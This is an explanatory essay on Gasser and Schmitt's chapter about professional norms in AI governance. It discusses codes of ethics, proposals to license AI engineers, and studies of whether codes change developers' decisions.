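# Gasser and Schmitt on Professional Norms in the Governance of AI

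## What Gasser and Schmitt argue

"The Role of Professional Norms in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" is a chapter by Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020). Gasser, a legal scholar, was then executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, where Schmitt also worked. They ask what the shared standards of the people who build AI can add to law and to the rules that companies write for themselves.

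Gasser and Schmitt announced the chapter in 2019 in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance*, where they wrote that professional norms "can only play a limited role" and are "certainly not sufficient". They also called themselves optimists and saw professional norms as a "reservoir of contextual norms" that accountability mechanisms for AI might draw on. An accountability mechanism is a procedure, such as a lawsuit, an audit or a disciplinary hearing, in which someone must answer for a decision and can face consequences.

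### Professions, norms and codes

A profession is an occupation with specialised knowledge, shared training and standards, and some control over who practises it and how. Medicine and law are the usual examples. A professional norm is a standard of conduct, written or unwritten, that members of an occupation expect of one another whoever employs them. An accountant who moves to another firm, for example, is still expected not to sign false accounts. Suppose a software engineer thinks it wrong to release a diagnostic program without testing it on the kind of patients it will serve. That is a professional norm if engineers at other firms would think less of anyone who did so, but a private conviction if nobody else cares.

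A code of ethics is a professional association's written statement of such norms. In *Ethics Codes*, Charles Sampford and Hugh Breakey describe codes for professionals as official, public documents that set out obligations, standards and principles. The best-known codes in computing come from two membership societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). A code can read much like a statute or like company AI principles, the rules a firm writes for its own AI work, but the three differ in who writes them, who has to follow them and what happens to those who don't.

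| | Who writes it and can change it | Who has to follow it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, regulators, courts | Everyone within its scope | Fines, damages, prosecution |
| Code of ethics | A professional association | The association's members, whoever employs them | Anything from colleagues' disapproval to expulsion; loss of the right to practise where the law backs the code |
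| Company AI principles | The company | The company's own staff | Whatever the company decides |

A code of ethics therefore has a narrower reach than a law, but no single employer can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

Codes also differ among themselves. Mark Frankel, in *Professional Codes* (1989), treats a profession as a "normative reference group", meaning the people whose expectations an individual practitioner looks to when deciding how to behave. Frankel traces codes to a bargain under strain, in which professions want autonomy and the public wants them to answer for what they do. He sorts the results into three types:

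- An aspirational code declares ideals to strive towards. Barb Whitenect of the Canadian Association of Social Workers used this very word in 2025 for the association's new code, as ASWB's *Professional regulation* reports.
- An educational code helps members to understand and interpret their work, for example with a commentary on what an engineer should do when a client wants to reuse personal data for a new purpose.
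- A regulatory code lays down rules as a basis for monitoring and discipline, such as the rule that a lawyer may not represent both sides in one lawsuit.

*Examining the professional codes of design organisations* points out, in its account of Frankel, that the types lie on a continuum and that one document usually contains something of each. Older professions lean towards rules. The Jubilee Centre (2023), a British research centre on character and virtue, found that professional documents rarely mention ethics. They use the term "standards" in medicine, nursing and teaching, and more often "conduct" in law and business.

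### AI ethics between 2018 and 2020

The handbook comes from a short period when there were many ethical principles for AI but little binding law. Its editors had the idea in late 2017 and were inviting authors by the summer of 2018, as they recount in the *Editors' Preface* (2020). One question they set for the chapter's part of the book was what role the self-regulation of professional ethics has to play.

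Google published its AI principles in June 2018. By 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues had collected 84 documents of AI principles and guidelines. According to the summary in C4E Journal, which hosts the handbook's online companion, the documents converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but differed on what those words meant and how to put them into practice. The European Commission did not propose its AI Act until 2021, so the nearest thing to binding AI law in Europe at the time was the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers some automated decisions.

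The many principles with little to back them up drew accusations of ethics washing, which means using ethical statements to look responsible or ward off regulation without changing conduct. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, compiled an inventory of guidelines in 2019 and concluded, as C4E Journal summarises it, that many companies were merely "virtue signaling" because their guidelines had no internal enforcement. But AlgorithmWatch added that a company's employees, advocacy organisations and academics could still try to hold it to what it had published. Gasser and Schmitt have a similar hope for professional norms.

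### The layered model of 2017

Gasser had already described AI governance as a combination of several kinds of rules. In *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (2017), he and Virgilio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, start from three difficulties. First, only a few experts understand the techniques, so developers know far more about their systems than consumers or policymakers do. Second, people disagree about what they want from AI, particularly where a design trades one good against another. Third, even where people agree, ordinary lawmaking is poorly suited to a technology this uncertain and complex.

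Gasser and Almeida conclude that commands from the state will not be enough, and they propose a layered model borrowed from engineering. Engineers manage a complex system by splitting it into modules that they can work on more or less separately, and they can stack these modules in layers. Their model has three layers between society and AI applications.

The technical layer, at the bottom, consists of the algorithms and data. Rules at this level cover how to build a system and handle its data. The paper's example is a set of principles for algorithms from a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany: responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness.

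The next layer, the ethical layer, contains general principles for judging what any AI system does. For example, an insurer's program violates the principle of equal treatment if it charges some customers more because of their gender or age. Gasser and Almeida name human rights as an important source of such principles and cite the IEEE's general principles for autonomous systems as another example of emerging AI ethics norms.

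The top layer is the social and legal one, where governments and others create institutions and allocate responsibility. The paper cites a proposal for a public body with the power to define AI, exempt some research from strict liability and set up a certification process.

Professional norms have no layer of their own in this scheme. The IEEE example puts them in the ethical layer, but the Dagstuhl principles, which also came from people in the field, are in the technical one. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022), which develops a governance model for organisations, lists "norms" next to regulation and legislation when it describes Gasser and Almeida's top layer. Professional norms therefore seem to belong to all three layers. How they move between layers is more important than which layer they are in. Gasser and Almeida write that specific norms for regulating AI can start from principles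 that emerge in the lower layers. They expected standards and principles in the near term and national legislation on mature applications later. This already contains much of the argument about professional norms, which is that practitioners work out a standard and institutions with more power adopt it.

Other layered models leave the professions out. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists, in order, laws, standards, standardised assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification, and assigns the upper layers to governments and standards organisations. Standards organisations write specifications for products and processes, but they do not oversee the conduct of members, which professions claim to do.

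### From AI professionals to a reservoir of norms

Ten of the chapter's eighteen pages deal with what the handbook's index calls "AI professions", in the plural. For those pages, the index also lists the IEEE, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the International Conference on Machine Learning and the Association of Internet Researchers, along with the campaign groups Access Now and Amnesty International and the corporate codes of Google and Microsoft. The index gives subjects, not conclusions, but these entries suggest that no single association represents AI work and that its norms come from learned societies, research conferences, activist organisations and employers.

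Including the employers creates a difficulty, because a company's principles apply only within the company and last only as long as management wants them. If these principles count as professional norms, AI has plenty of such norms, but many of them lack the independence from employers that makes a professional norm worth having. It is safer to say that company principles may include professional norms that engineers have brought in.

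It is also unclear who belongs to the occupation. C4E Journal lists, for this chapter, a 2018 *Wired* report on hobbyists who built AI with freely available tools. They included a small business owner whose program checked in dry cleaning and a civil engineer with a miniature self-driving vehicle. Neither would need to belong to a professional body to do this.

The companion also shows which research on professions Gasser and Schmitt drew on. It marks twelve titles with asterisks, including Frankel's, and these seem to make up the chapter's own short bibliography. Julia Evetts (2003) studies why so many occupations now want to call themselves professions. Mirko Noordegraaf (2007) describes a shift from "pure" professions, which control their own work, to "hybrid" ones, which mix professional control with other kinds. Michael Davis (2015) examines engineering as a profession. On this view,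 an occupation can be partly professional, and the question for AI is how professional it has become. Four of the twelve titles concern gender or race in architecture, law, computing and professional roles generally. They are relevant to the argument because norms that develop within an occupation will reflect the people in it.

In the Berkman Klein Center summary, Gasser and Schmitt call professional norms insufficient, with a link to their earlier reflections on layered governance. Their reasoning seems to be that AI governance needs several kinds of rule, so no one kind is enough. That is sound as far as it goes, but it would make law insufficient too. The claim that professional norms have only a *limited* role is stronger and needs reasons specific to professions.

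The summary does not give reasons for the verdict, but one of the asterisked readings may. Andrew Abbott (1983) compared codes across professions and found, among other regularities, that codes are individualistic and that enforcement depends on visibility. Both features fit AI badly. Large teams build AI systems, so it is hard to identify the person responsible under a code written for individuals. The 2017 paper had already stressed how little outsiders can see of how a system works, which makes misconduct hard to notice. These reasons are inferences from what Gasser and Schmitt read and wrote elsewhere, so they should carry less weight than the verdict, which is in the authors' own words. The chapter also discusses ethics washing, on the first of its two pages about how norms are implemented.

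The hopeful part of Gasser and Schmitt's argument concerns "bottom-up" dynamics, in which practitioners meet a problem before legislators do and develop expectations about how to handle it. By "contextual" the authors presumably mean that these expectations fit a particular kind of work. A statute may require "appropriate" testing, for example, but people who build medical imaging software have a view about what that means for their software. Such views are useful to anyone who has to judge a developer's conduct and would otherwise have no specific standard.

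The two parts of the argument are compatible because a professional norm that fails to restrain an engineer can still give a judge, an auditor or a journalist a standard for holding that engineer to account.

### One norm, from engineers to legislators

The chapter's pages on "governance effects" cover implementation, accountability mechanisms, public opinion and law. The following example, which is not Gasser and Schmitt's own, goes through them in that order.

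One example is the norm that a machine should not pass itself off as a human. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that carried on phone conversations in a human-sounding voice. The next year, in an article that C4E Journal lists for the chapter, Daniel O'Leary argued that such impersonation went against evolving codes of ethics in computing. So far this is an opinion within the occupation, backed only by colleagues' disapproval.

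Suppose a firm puts the norm into its design guidelines for chatbots. (The chapter covers Microsoft's guidelines for conversational AI, among other documents.) A product team then has to build a disclosure into the opening of each call. If the firm also has a review board, the board can ask whether the team has done so and hold back the launch if it has not. Someone then has to answer for a decision, and the norm has become part of an accountability mechanism, although the firm can abolish that mechanism.

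Outsiders can also use the norm. A reporter who finds an undisclosed bot can write that the company broke a rule its own engineers accept, which is more damaging than calling the bot creepy. A customer who lost money by trusting the voice might sue, and a court deciding whether the developer took reasonable care could look at the codes and guidelines to see what careful developers do. A legislature may also turn the norm into a legal duty. For example, Gasser reports in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* that Brazil's draft AI law requires transparency when AI systems interact with people.

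There is evidence for this last step, in which soft norms become law. Thomas Burri, an international lawyer, shows in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* how ethical frameworks for AI influenced the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. But these frameworks set ethical norms for AI in general, so it remains unclear how much the professions themselves contributed.

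### Professional norms in Gasser's 2024 writings

*Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, which Gasser finished in March 2024, deals mostly with the EU's AI Act, a US executive order and draft laws in Canada and Brazil. Gasser notes that hard law has gained momentum after a phase that emphasised ethical norms. In the paper, a "normative field" means all the principles, rules, standards and decision-making procedures that bear on AI. The field has many centres of decision and no final authority, and Gasser compares it to a tropical garden.

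Gasser sorts norms by function. Constraining norms, such as bans on facial recognition, limit what people may build or use. Enabling norms promote development through subsidies or sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision. Levelling norms reduce imbalances, for instance by making companies disclose what users could not otherwise know.

Professional associations appear in the field as both makers and enforcers of norms. But Gasser remarks that professional best practices have a very different scope and reach from mandatory law, and the chapter's table of governance instruments, which ranges from prohibitions and certification to audits and sanctions, doesn't list professional codes or professional discipline. *Governing AI With Intelligence*, an essay Gasser published in *Issues in Science and Technology* that summer, mentions the associations in only one sentence, as bodies such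 as the IEEE that issue best practices. The "deep reservoir" in the 2024 chapter is the entire range of techniques that governing bodies can use, whereas in 2019 the reservoir consisted of professional norms.

One passage in that chapter gives the professions a larger role. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had studied how companies in the United States and Europe handled privacy before the General Data Protection Regulation. Gasser concludes from their work that awareness, support from leadership and professional culture were critical to the outcome, whichever approach lawmakers had chosen. In the 2019 summary, professional norms supply standards that a court or a legislature can adopt, whereas here they also influence how much effect an existing law has, because the people who carry it out decide that partly by the standards of their occupation.

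## Whether AI engineers can enforce norms as doctors and lawyers do

### What the computing societies can require and punish

In their written codes, the two big computing societies expect a lot of their members. The ACM code (2018) makes the public good the primary consideration in computing work. It requires computing professionals to report signs of risk that might lead to harm, and allows whistleblowing if their managers do nothing. It also calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should keep reassessing them or not deploy the system. Under the code, engineers should ultimately use their own ethical judgment to decide whether to take on an assignment. IEEE members promise to put the public's safety, health and welfare first, to protect privacy and to disclose dangers.

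The ACM addresses its code to all computing professionals, including students, but only those who join commit to following it. The IEEE accepts complaints about its members and staff, and about outsiders who take part in its activities. Membership in both is voluntary, so an engineer at an AI company who never joined either body and doesn't attend their conferences faces little risk of discipline from them.

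Engineers who belong to a professional society risk somewhat more than those who don't. Under the procedure in force at the ACM in August 2022, complaints go to the chair of its ethics committee, who can recommend a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or publications, suspension or expulsion. If the member contests this, the ACM Council normally holds a hearing, and a sanction needs the votes of three-fourths of all Council members. SIGCHI, the ACM's group for human-computer interaction, lists further penalties, including permanent ineligibility for awards. The IEEE bylaws (2022) require a vote of two-thirds of the directors present to uphold an expulsion. Expulsion is the most severe penalty either society can impose, and it does not itself prevent an engineer from continuing in the same job.

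For an academic, a publication ban may well hurt more than expulsion, and the societies have real power over academic life. In early 2023 an ACM committee reported that the publications board's ethics and plagiarism committee received roughly 100 complaints a year, about 35 of them actionable. Five to ten complaints a year were made under the code of ethics, and two to five of those were within scope and had enough evidence for an investigation. These figures only count reports of misconduct, but they suggest that the ACM polices what people do in its journals far more than what they build at work. The 2022 procedure also lets the chair and chief executive decline a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in it or if it is already the subject of legal action. Many disputes over a company's product would meet one of these conditions.

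A state medical board in the United States can revoke a doctor's licence, and a doctor without one may not practise. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, lists the other penalties in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025): suspension, limits on the kind of work, compulsory training, fines and probation. Lawyers can likewise be disbarred. In both fields, the profession sets the standards and the state enforces them through licensing, a legal rule that only people with an official permit may do certain work.

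Sharma reports that boards are short of staff and money and underenforce their standards. Sharma also reports that the public often sees professional discipline as too slow, too secret and too soft. So although medicine shows the powers a profession can have over its members, it is not a model of reliable enforcement.

### What medicine has that AI development lacks

Licensing is only one of the things that separate the two fields. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, started from the observation that AI principles had come to resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, and asked whether they could work as well outside medicine. He found four differences that made him doubt it. Compared with medicine, AI development lacks common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice,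 and legal and professional accountability. (A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests before one's own.)

Accountability is the easiest of these to supply. Doctors answer to malpractice courts, licensing boards and ethics committees. Mittelstadt notes that the harshest penalty the ACM and the IEEE can impose is expulsion, which doesn't affect anyone's ability to work because the occupation isn't licensed. A legislature could change that through professionalisation, which in practice usually means giving an occupation common training, entry requirements, a binding code and disciplinary procedures. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting with cases such as facial recognition for the police. He also points out that proposals to license computing professionals are old and have had little uptake.

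Professionalisation could also help develop methods for applying principles, but slowly. Doctors rarely reason from "beneficence" at the bedside, because hospital policies, review committees and earlier cases have already turned the principle into guidance they can use. AI developers who read that a system must be fair have to work out for themselves whether this means, for example, equal error rates or equal approval rates, and people can reasonably disagree about the answer. A professional body could collect cases and publish rulings on them, but it would need access to what companies do. Mittelstadt observes that researchers have mostly tested methods for building values into design in universities, where there is less pressure to release products.

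Legislation cannot give AI engineers a history like medicine's. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and much of modern research ethics came out of atrocities and scandals, from the Nazi experiments to the Tuskegee syphilis study. Mittelstadt adds that AI developers come from many disciplines, work in large teams and may never see the people their systems affect. Still, a long history may matter less than he implies, since an occupation can evidently become much more professional without a distinguished past. According to Sharma, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students in the mid-1800s could not write, and American medicine raised its standards after a wave of malpractice suits, through licensing, longer courses and tougher entrance exams.

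The lack of common aims is the hardest obstacle to remove. Doctor and patient both want the patient to get well, even if the hospital has other aims. The developer of a credit-scoring model works for the bank, while the applicant, whose interests conflict with the bank's, bears the consequences of the model's errors. Mittelstadt grants that hospitals also have budgets, but replies that strict regulation keeps money from overriding the patient's welfare. A licensing law could give AI engineers a duty towards the people affected by their systems, but the bank's and the applicant's interests would still conflict. The engineer would risk losing their licence by favouring the bank, or their salary by favouring the applicant.

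Mittelstadt wants both licensing and an ethics of AI organisations. He objects that many AI ethics initiatives produce something like a professional code, which directs attention to individual wrongdoers and away from their employers' business models. Much the same objection applies to licensing, which also disciplines individuals.

### Why one engineer's refusal changes little

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) examine the conflict between conscience and salary in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*. In their opening case, developers discover late in a project that their hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing the problem may reduce the tool's performance. The developers tell management, which dismisses their concern and perhaps threatens to replace them. The three researchers generalised the case from the accounts of developers who have approached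 them at conferences and asked whether they should risk their jobs.

Strümke and colleagues define a social dilemma as a situation in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but the disadvantage to each individual is so great that they don't. Society wants ethical AI, the company wants profit and survival, and the developer wants ethical AI but wants to stay employed more. A developer who refuses harmful work bears all the consequences of refusing, and society gains nothing if someone else then does the work.

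Suppose ten engineers are qualified to build a discriminatory hiring tool, and nine are willing. The tenth refuses and is fired, the company turns to one of the other nine, and the tool comes out a week late. Now suppose all ten need a licence and would lose it for building such a tool. The company gains nothing by firing the engineer who refuses, because the other nine will refuse too. The work stops without requiring unusual courage from any of them.

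Enforcing norms through a licence depends on the licence binding nearly everyone. Suppose a company needs only one willing engineer to build a tool that violates the norms, and each engineer independently has probability *p* of being willing. With *n* engineers, the chance that the company finds at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 20 per cent and there are ten engineers, the chance is 89 per cent, so the tool probably gets built even though most of them object. A licence that cuts *p* to 2 per cent lowers the chance to 18 per cent, but if the company can recruit from a hundred engineers, the chance rises to 87 per cent. A project that needs a large team of specialists is easier to block than one that needs a single person.

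The protection fails if the company can get the work done without the ten. It might give the job to staff who need no licence, move it to a country without such a law, or hand it to an AI agent. The last option hardly existed when Strümke and colleagues wrote, and it is the biggest problem for their argument because an agent has no livelihood that a board could threaten.

Strümke and colleagues want AI development to become a single profession modelled on medicine, with a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk systems. National organisations would register developers and maintain the profession's codes, and developers could lose their licences for unethical conduct. Strümke and colleagues expect licensing to help companies too, because a company that behaves well would not have to worry about being undercut if its competitors could not find developers for unethical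 work.

Strümke and colleagues concede that codes may matter less than they believe and that medicine does not always protect its own dissenters. They also cite Gasser and Schmitt, who describe the unsettled meanings of "AI", "profession" and "professional ethics" as "a perfect definitional storm". Gasser and Schmitt speculate that a crisis might create an AI profession, as crises gave rise to modern medical ethics, whereas Strümke and colleagues want to act before there is one. But their solution also requires agreement on what counts as unethical. A code can settle that for a rigged hiring tool, but engineers disagree in good faith about face recognition for the police. There, a code would either stay vague, leaving dissenters as unprotected as before, or impose one side's view on the other.

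The IEEE offers much weaker protection. Its bylaws let it support engineers who risk their livelihood by following its code, for instance by publishing an opinion in their favour or taking part in a case as a friend of the court. This might help someone who has already lost a job, but it does nothing about the nine colleagues.

### A licence for AI engineers

Sharma describes a licensing system in much more detail. The proposal starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosis and prognosis, some within four weeks. Later reviews found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested them. Sharma blames engineers who either did not know how to do better or had orders not to. Sharma also argues that regulators are too slow and have too little expertise to prescribe good engineering, and that plaintiffs struggle to prove what went wrong inside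 a system that nobody fully understands.

The remedy is a set of institutions that depend on one another. Universities would offer accredited degrees with compulsory courses in safety, security and ethics. A federal board, set up by statute and including members of the public, would license engineers. The board and professional associations would together issue practice guidelines far more specific than the ACM code, which Sharma calls threadbare next to medical guidelines. Sharma contrasts the code with the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years of literature reviews and field tests. Tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues or the public and could suspend or revoke licences.

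Only commercial work would need a licence. Sharma exempts academic research and open-source contributions, reasoning that a physician who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. The board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Training a model surely does, but compiling the data or testing the result might not. The board could also create different grades of licence for different work, much as nurse practitioners now do some work once reserved for physicians.

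Licensing AI engineers would expose them to malpractice liability. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care and may conclude that an entire trade has been careless. In a malpractice case, the test is customary care, meaning what expert witnesses say responsible members of the profession do. Sharma argues that courts will not apply this test to AI engineers unless a formal licensing system exists. Outsiders harmed by an AI system could then sue the engineer, who could not avoid liability by writing a disclaimer into a contract. Employers would probably pay for the insurance, which would give them a reason to stop asking for reckless work. Engineers would also gain a defence against lawsuits if they followed accepted practice, and a good answer to a manager who wants to skip a safety test.

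Individual engineers can be held responsible even when they work in large teams. When walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, one engineer argued that each member of the design team was responsible only for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee disagreed, and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of its structural elements. Sharma would likewise hold whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for all of it, from data curation to adversarial testing. This directly addresses the problem of many hands, but the responsibility is harder for an AI engineer to meet, because engineers cannot calculate a model's behaviour as they can the load on a steel rod.

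Sharma takes the economic objection to licensing most seriously. Licences keep out competitors and raise prices, often for no good reason. American cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma replies that even the harshest critics accept licensing where customers cannot judge the quality of a service and mistakes hurt other people, and that AI meets both conditions. Safeguards would include a board with equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers, antitrust supervision and proper funding. A separate agency could enforce the standards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does in accounting.

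The objection that AI has no settled standards is harder to answer. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has considered malpractice liability for software engineers, doubts that it suits AI for this reason. Sharma answers that medicine and law are also partly arts, and that a young field develops standards by professionalising. That may be true in the long run, but in the meantime a customary care standard would have courts judge engineers by what most engineers do. If most release systems after a few weeks of testing, a few weeks would be enough. Liability would therefore achieve little until the new guidelines were good and ahead of common practice.

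The exemptions also matter more than Sharma allows. An unlicensed researcher can train a model and publish it, and a company can then build a product around it. A licensed engineer would still have to approve the product, but the person whose choices made the model dangerous would be outside the licensing system. A federal board also has no authority over engineers abroad. In the earlier illustration, Sharma's scheme would bind most of the ten engineers, but the company could still call the several it doesn't bind.

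A less ambitious approach is to rely on existing professions. In *Leveraging Professional Ethics for Responsible AI* (2024), Nicholas Diakopoulos and co-authors propose using the professional ethics of the field in which an AI system will be used, with journalism as their example. Someone who builds a tool to summarise news could start from what journalists already expect of one another, such as checking facts and correcting errors in public. This avoids two of Mittelstadt's difficulties, because the profession already has a history and a set of worked cases. It also suits the many AI projects whose staff include doctors or lawyers with their own codes.

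Borrowing ethics from an established profession can tell AI developers what good conduct would be in a particular field, which is a large part of what they lack, but it does less for enforcement. Penalties still depend on somebody holding a licence or facing a lawsuit. Journalists in most democracies need no licence, so their norms have hardly more legal force than the ACM's. Doctors do need one, but a medical board can discipline a doctor who relies on a bad diagnostic tool, not the programmer who built it. Borrowed ethics also fit general-purpose models poorly, since the same model may draft a news story, a contract and a treatment plan.

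### What a credential certifies when AI does the work

All of these proposals assume that the person with the credential does the work. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), Lauri Lovén, a computing researcher at the University of Oulu in Finland, questions that assumption even for the established professions. Lovén argues that AI now produces competent-looking judgment at almost no cost. Judgment of that kind used to be scarce, and licensing bodies exist to certify that a person has it. The law still requires a physician to prescribe and an engineer to sign off on a bridge. But a model may have sorted through the possible diagnoses or drafted the contract review, and licensing rules have no terms to describe what the professional then attests to by signing.

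The limited number of licence holders keeps the price of the service high while the cost of producing it collapses. Lovén expects the resulting profits to be politically unstable. The objection that licensing is protectionist is therefore stronger for an occupation only now considering it than it was for doctors a century ago, because the public would be paying for a small pool of engineers to approve work that is now plentiful.

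Lovén sketches three replacements for the all-purpose licence. A narrower credential could certify a person for one AI-assisted workflow, much as a pilot needs a type rating for a particular aircraft as well as a general certificate. A liability credential would make its holder strictly liable, even without proof of carelessness, for any AI-produced work they sign. Or auditors could certify the workflow rather than the person, and Lovén cites the auditing of research at investment banks as a precedent. The essay is an opinion piece with no data on how any of these would perform, and it is about medicine, law, engineering and accountancy, not AI development in particular.

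Applied to AI engineers, the liability credential would be similar to Sharma's seal of approval. It would also partly restore the argument about refusal, which AI agents weaken. If the law requires a licensed human to sign off before release, the company has to find someone willing to sign, regardless of who or what wrote the code. Auditing the workflow would instead move the duty from the engineer to the company. That may catch errors better, but the professional would no longer serve as an independent check.

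A signature is meaningful only if the signer has examined the work. Lovén argues that AI has reduced the effort of producing plausible work faster than the effort of verifying it. An engineer who has to approve a day's output from a team of coding agents can either delay the release to read it or sign without reading. Strict liability gives engineers a financial reason not to sign work they haven't read, though it may also drive careful people out of the job and leave it to those comfortable with the risk.

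## What studies show about codes and conduct

### An experiment with the ACM code

A code of ethics could change what engineers do without licences or lawsuits if reading it changed their decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined starting as lead developer at a fictional company, then responded to 11 vignettes, or short descriptions of ethical dilemmas. For each, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Seven vignettes came from questions programmers posted on an online forum, and four came from an earlier study of corporate codes.

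The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group, of 29 students and 49 professionals, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The control group, of 34 students and 56 professionals, read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any vignette, among students or professionals. In one vignette, a developer could finish a job by taking company data home on a personal drive or by staying late at work. 27 of the 29 students who had seen the code chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 in the control group. Another vignette resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software cheated on emissions tests. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had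 seen the code would build such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. The researchers also tracked whether the students had looked at the company page containing the code. Excluding two students who had barely looked at it did not change the result.

The experiment tested one reminder, using hypothetical choices. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people intended to do, and that a larger sample might have shown an effect. If opinion on a vignette is evenly divided, the two groups of professionals have to differ by roughly 1.96 × √(0.25/49 + 0.25/56), or 19 percentage points, for a single test to count the difference as significant. With 11 tests, the threshold is higher. The reminder therefore probably had no large effect, but the study could have missed a change in one answer in ten. The control group also received an ethical prompt, though a vaguer one,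 so the experiment compared the ACM code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no prompt.

The null result has little bearing on licensing schemes such as Sharma's. Reading a code for a few minutes can't reproduce years of training in it, and nobody in the fictional company could lose a job or a membership for choosing badly.

Nineteen students mentioned the real scandal when answering the Dieselgate vignette, and none of them would build the cheating software, whereas about 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that notorious cases may influence developers more than principles do. This is plausible, and it fits Mittelstadt's point that doctors work from earlier cases, but the researchers did not control which students knew about the Volkswagen scandal. Students who follow such news may have been more scrupulous to begin with, or may have recognised the respectable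 answer.

### What codes need in order to work

Murphy-Hill still thought the code worth having. In a 2018 press release from NC State, the university where the three researchers worked, he called keeping it up to date "an admirable thing for ACM to do". Gotterbarn, lead author of the 2018 ACM code, and Kreps defend codes more strongly in *Being a Data Professional*. They argue that codes express a profession's values, educate newcomers and help practitioners make decisions, and that support from leadership strengthens all this. They cite the software consultant Tom DeMarco for the attitude they want codes to correct: evil is the work of evil people, I am not evil, so nothing I do can be evil.

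The experiment didn't test the claim about education, since it didn't compare people who had trained with the code with people who hadn't. Only 39 of the 105 professionals knew beforehand that the ACM had a code. That may partly explain the code's poor result, but it also weakens the view that the code already represents the profession. The results count more directly against the claim about decisions, because the ACM describes its code as a basis for ethical decision-making, and McNamara and colleagues tested that use. Participants in the code group did read that the company had built its culture on the code, but this was only a statement by an imaginary employer. A real employer would have to show support from the top by, for example, delaying a product.

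Research on business codes, the rules that companies write for their own staff, offers more evidence on support and sanctions. In *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008), Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed 79 empirical studies. Thirty-five per cent found codes effective, 16 per cent found a weak relationship, 33 per cent found no significant one and 14 per cent had mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm. Much of the disagreement comes from the methods. Most of the studies asked people for their perceptions, and people tend to give flattering answers to questionnaires. Studies of students found more negative results, but Kaptein and Schwartz think it simplistic to test people's decisions straight after they have read a code. The same criticism applies to the ACM experiment, although the professionals in it responded no better than the students.

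Several of the studies in the review bear on what Gotterbarn and Kreps say about support:

- In an exercise with students, Laczniak and Inderrieden (1987) found that codes had an effect only if they came with sanctions.
- The Ethics Resource Center (1994) found that a code with nothing behind it worsened employees' perceptions of ethical behaviour at work, while one backed by training and an ethics office improved them.
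- Ford and colleagues (1982) described a boss who asks an employee to sign a report with inflated profits and destroy the real figures. Some participants learned that the company's code promised amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth. Their decisions differed from the others' by only 3 per cent.
- At Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands, damage to company vehicles fell by 25 per cent in the six months after a new code. This is a rare measurement of conduct rather than opinion, but it comes from a single employer with no comparison group.

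The defenders are probably right that codes need support, but in these studies the support came from employers. A professional association can't open an ethics office inside a company or tell a manager to stop inflating profits. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* (Somers, 2001) compared employers' codes with professional codes in a survey of 613 American management accountants. Accountants whose employer had a code perceived less wrongdoing. Professional codes had no influence on perceived wrongdoing or on whether accountants reported what they saw. The survey can't establish cause, because companies that adopt codes may be better behaved anyway. Still, accountancy is a far more organised profession than AI development, and its codes made no visible difference in this survey.

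Another figure from this literature needs correcting. Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, report that Schwartz conducted 57 interviews and found that "less than half of the codes" influence behaviour. In the original study, *The Nature of the Relationship between Corporate Codes of Ethics and Behaviour* (2001), Schwartz interviewed 57 employees, managers and ethics officers at four large Canadian companies, too few companies for a meaningful percentage of codes. The abstract gives no such proportion and calls codes "a potential factor" in behaviour. Schwartz and Kaptein later reviewed the field and listed the study among those showing a weak positive relationship. It is better read as an account of how codes can work than as a measure of how often they fail.

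### When two values conflict

Gogoll and colleagues' main argument doesn't depend on that figure. They argue that codes are underdetermined, meaning their values are too general to settle what to do in a particular case. Most codes, for instance, list privacy and transparency without ranking them, and a developer often can't fully achieve both.

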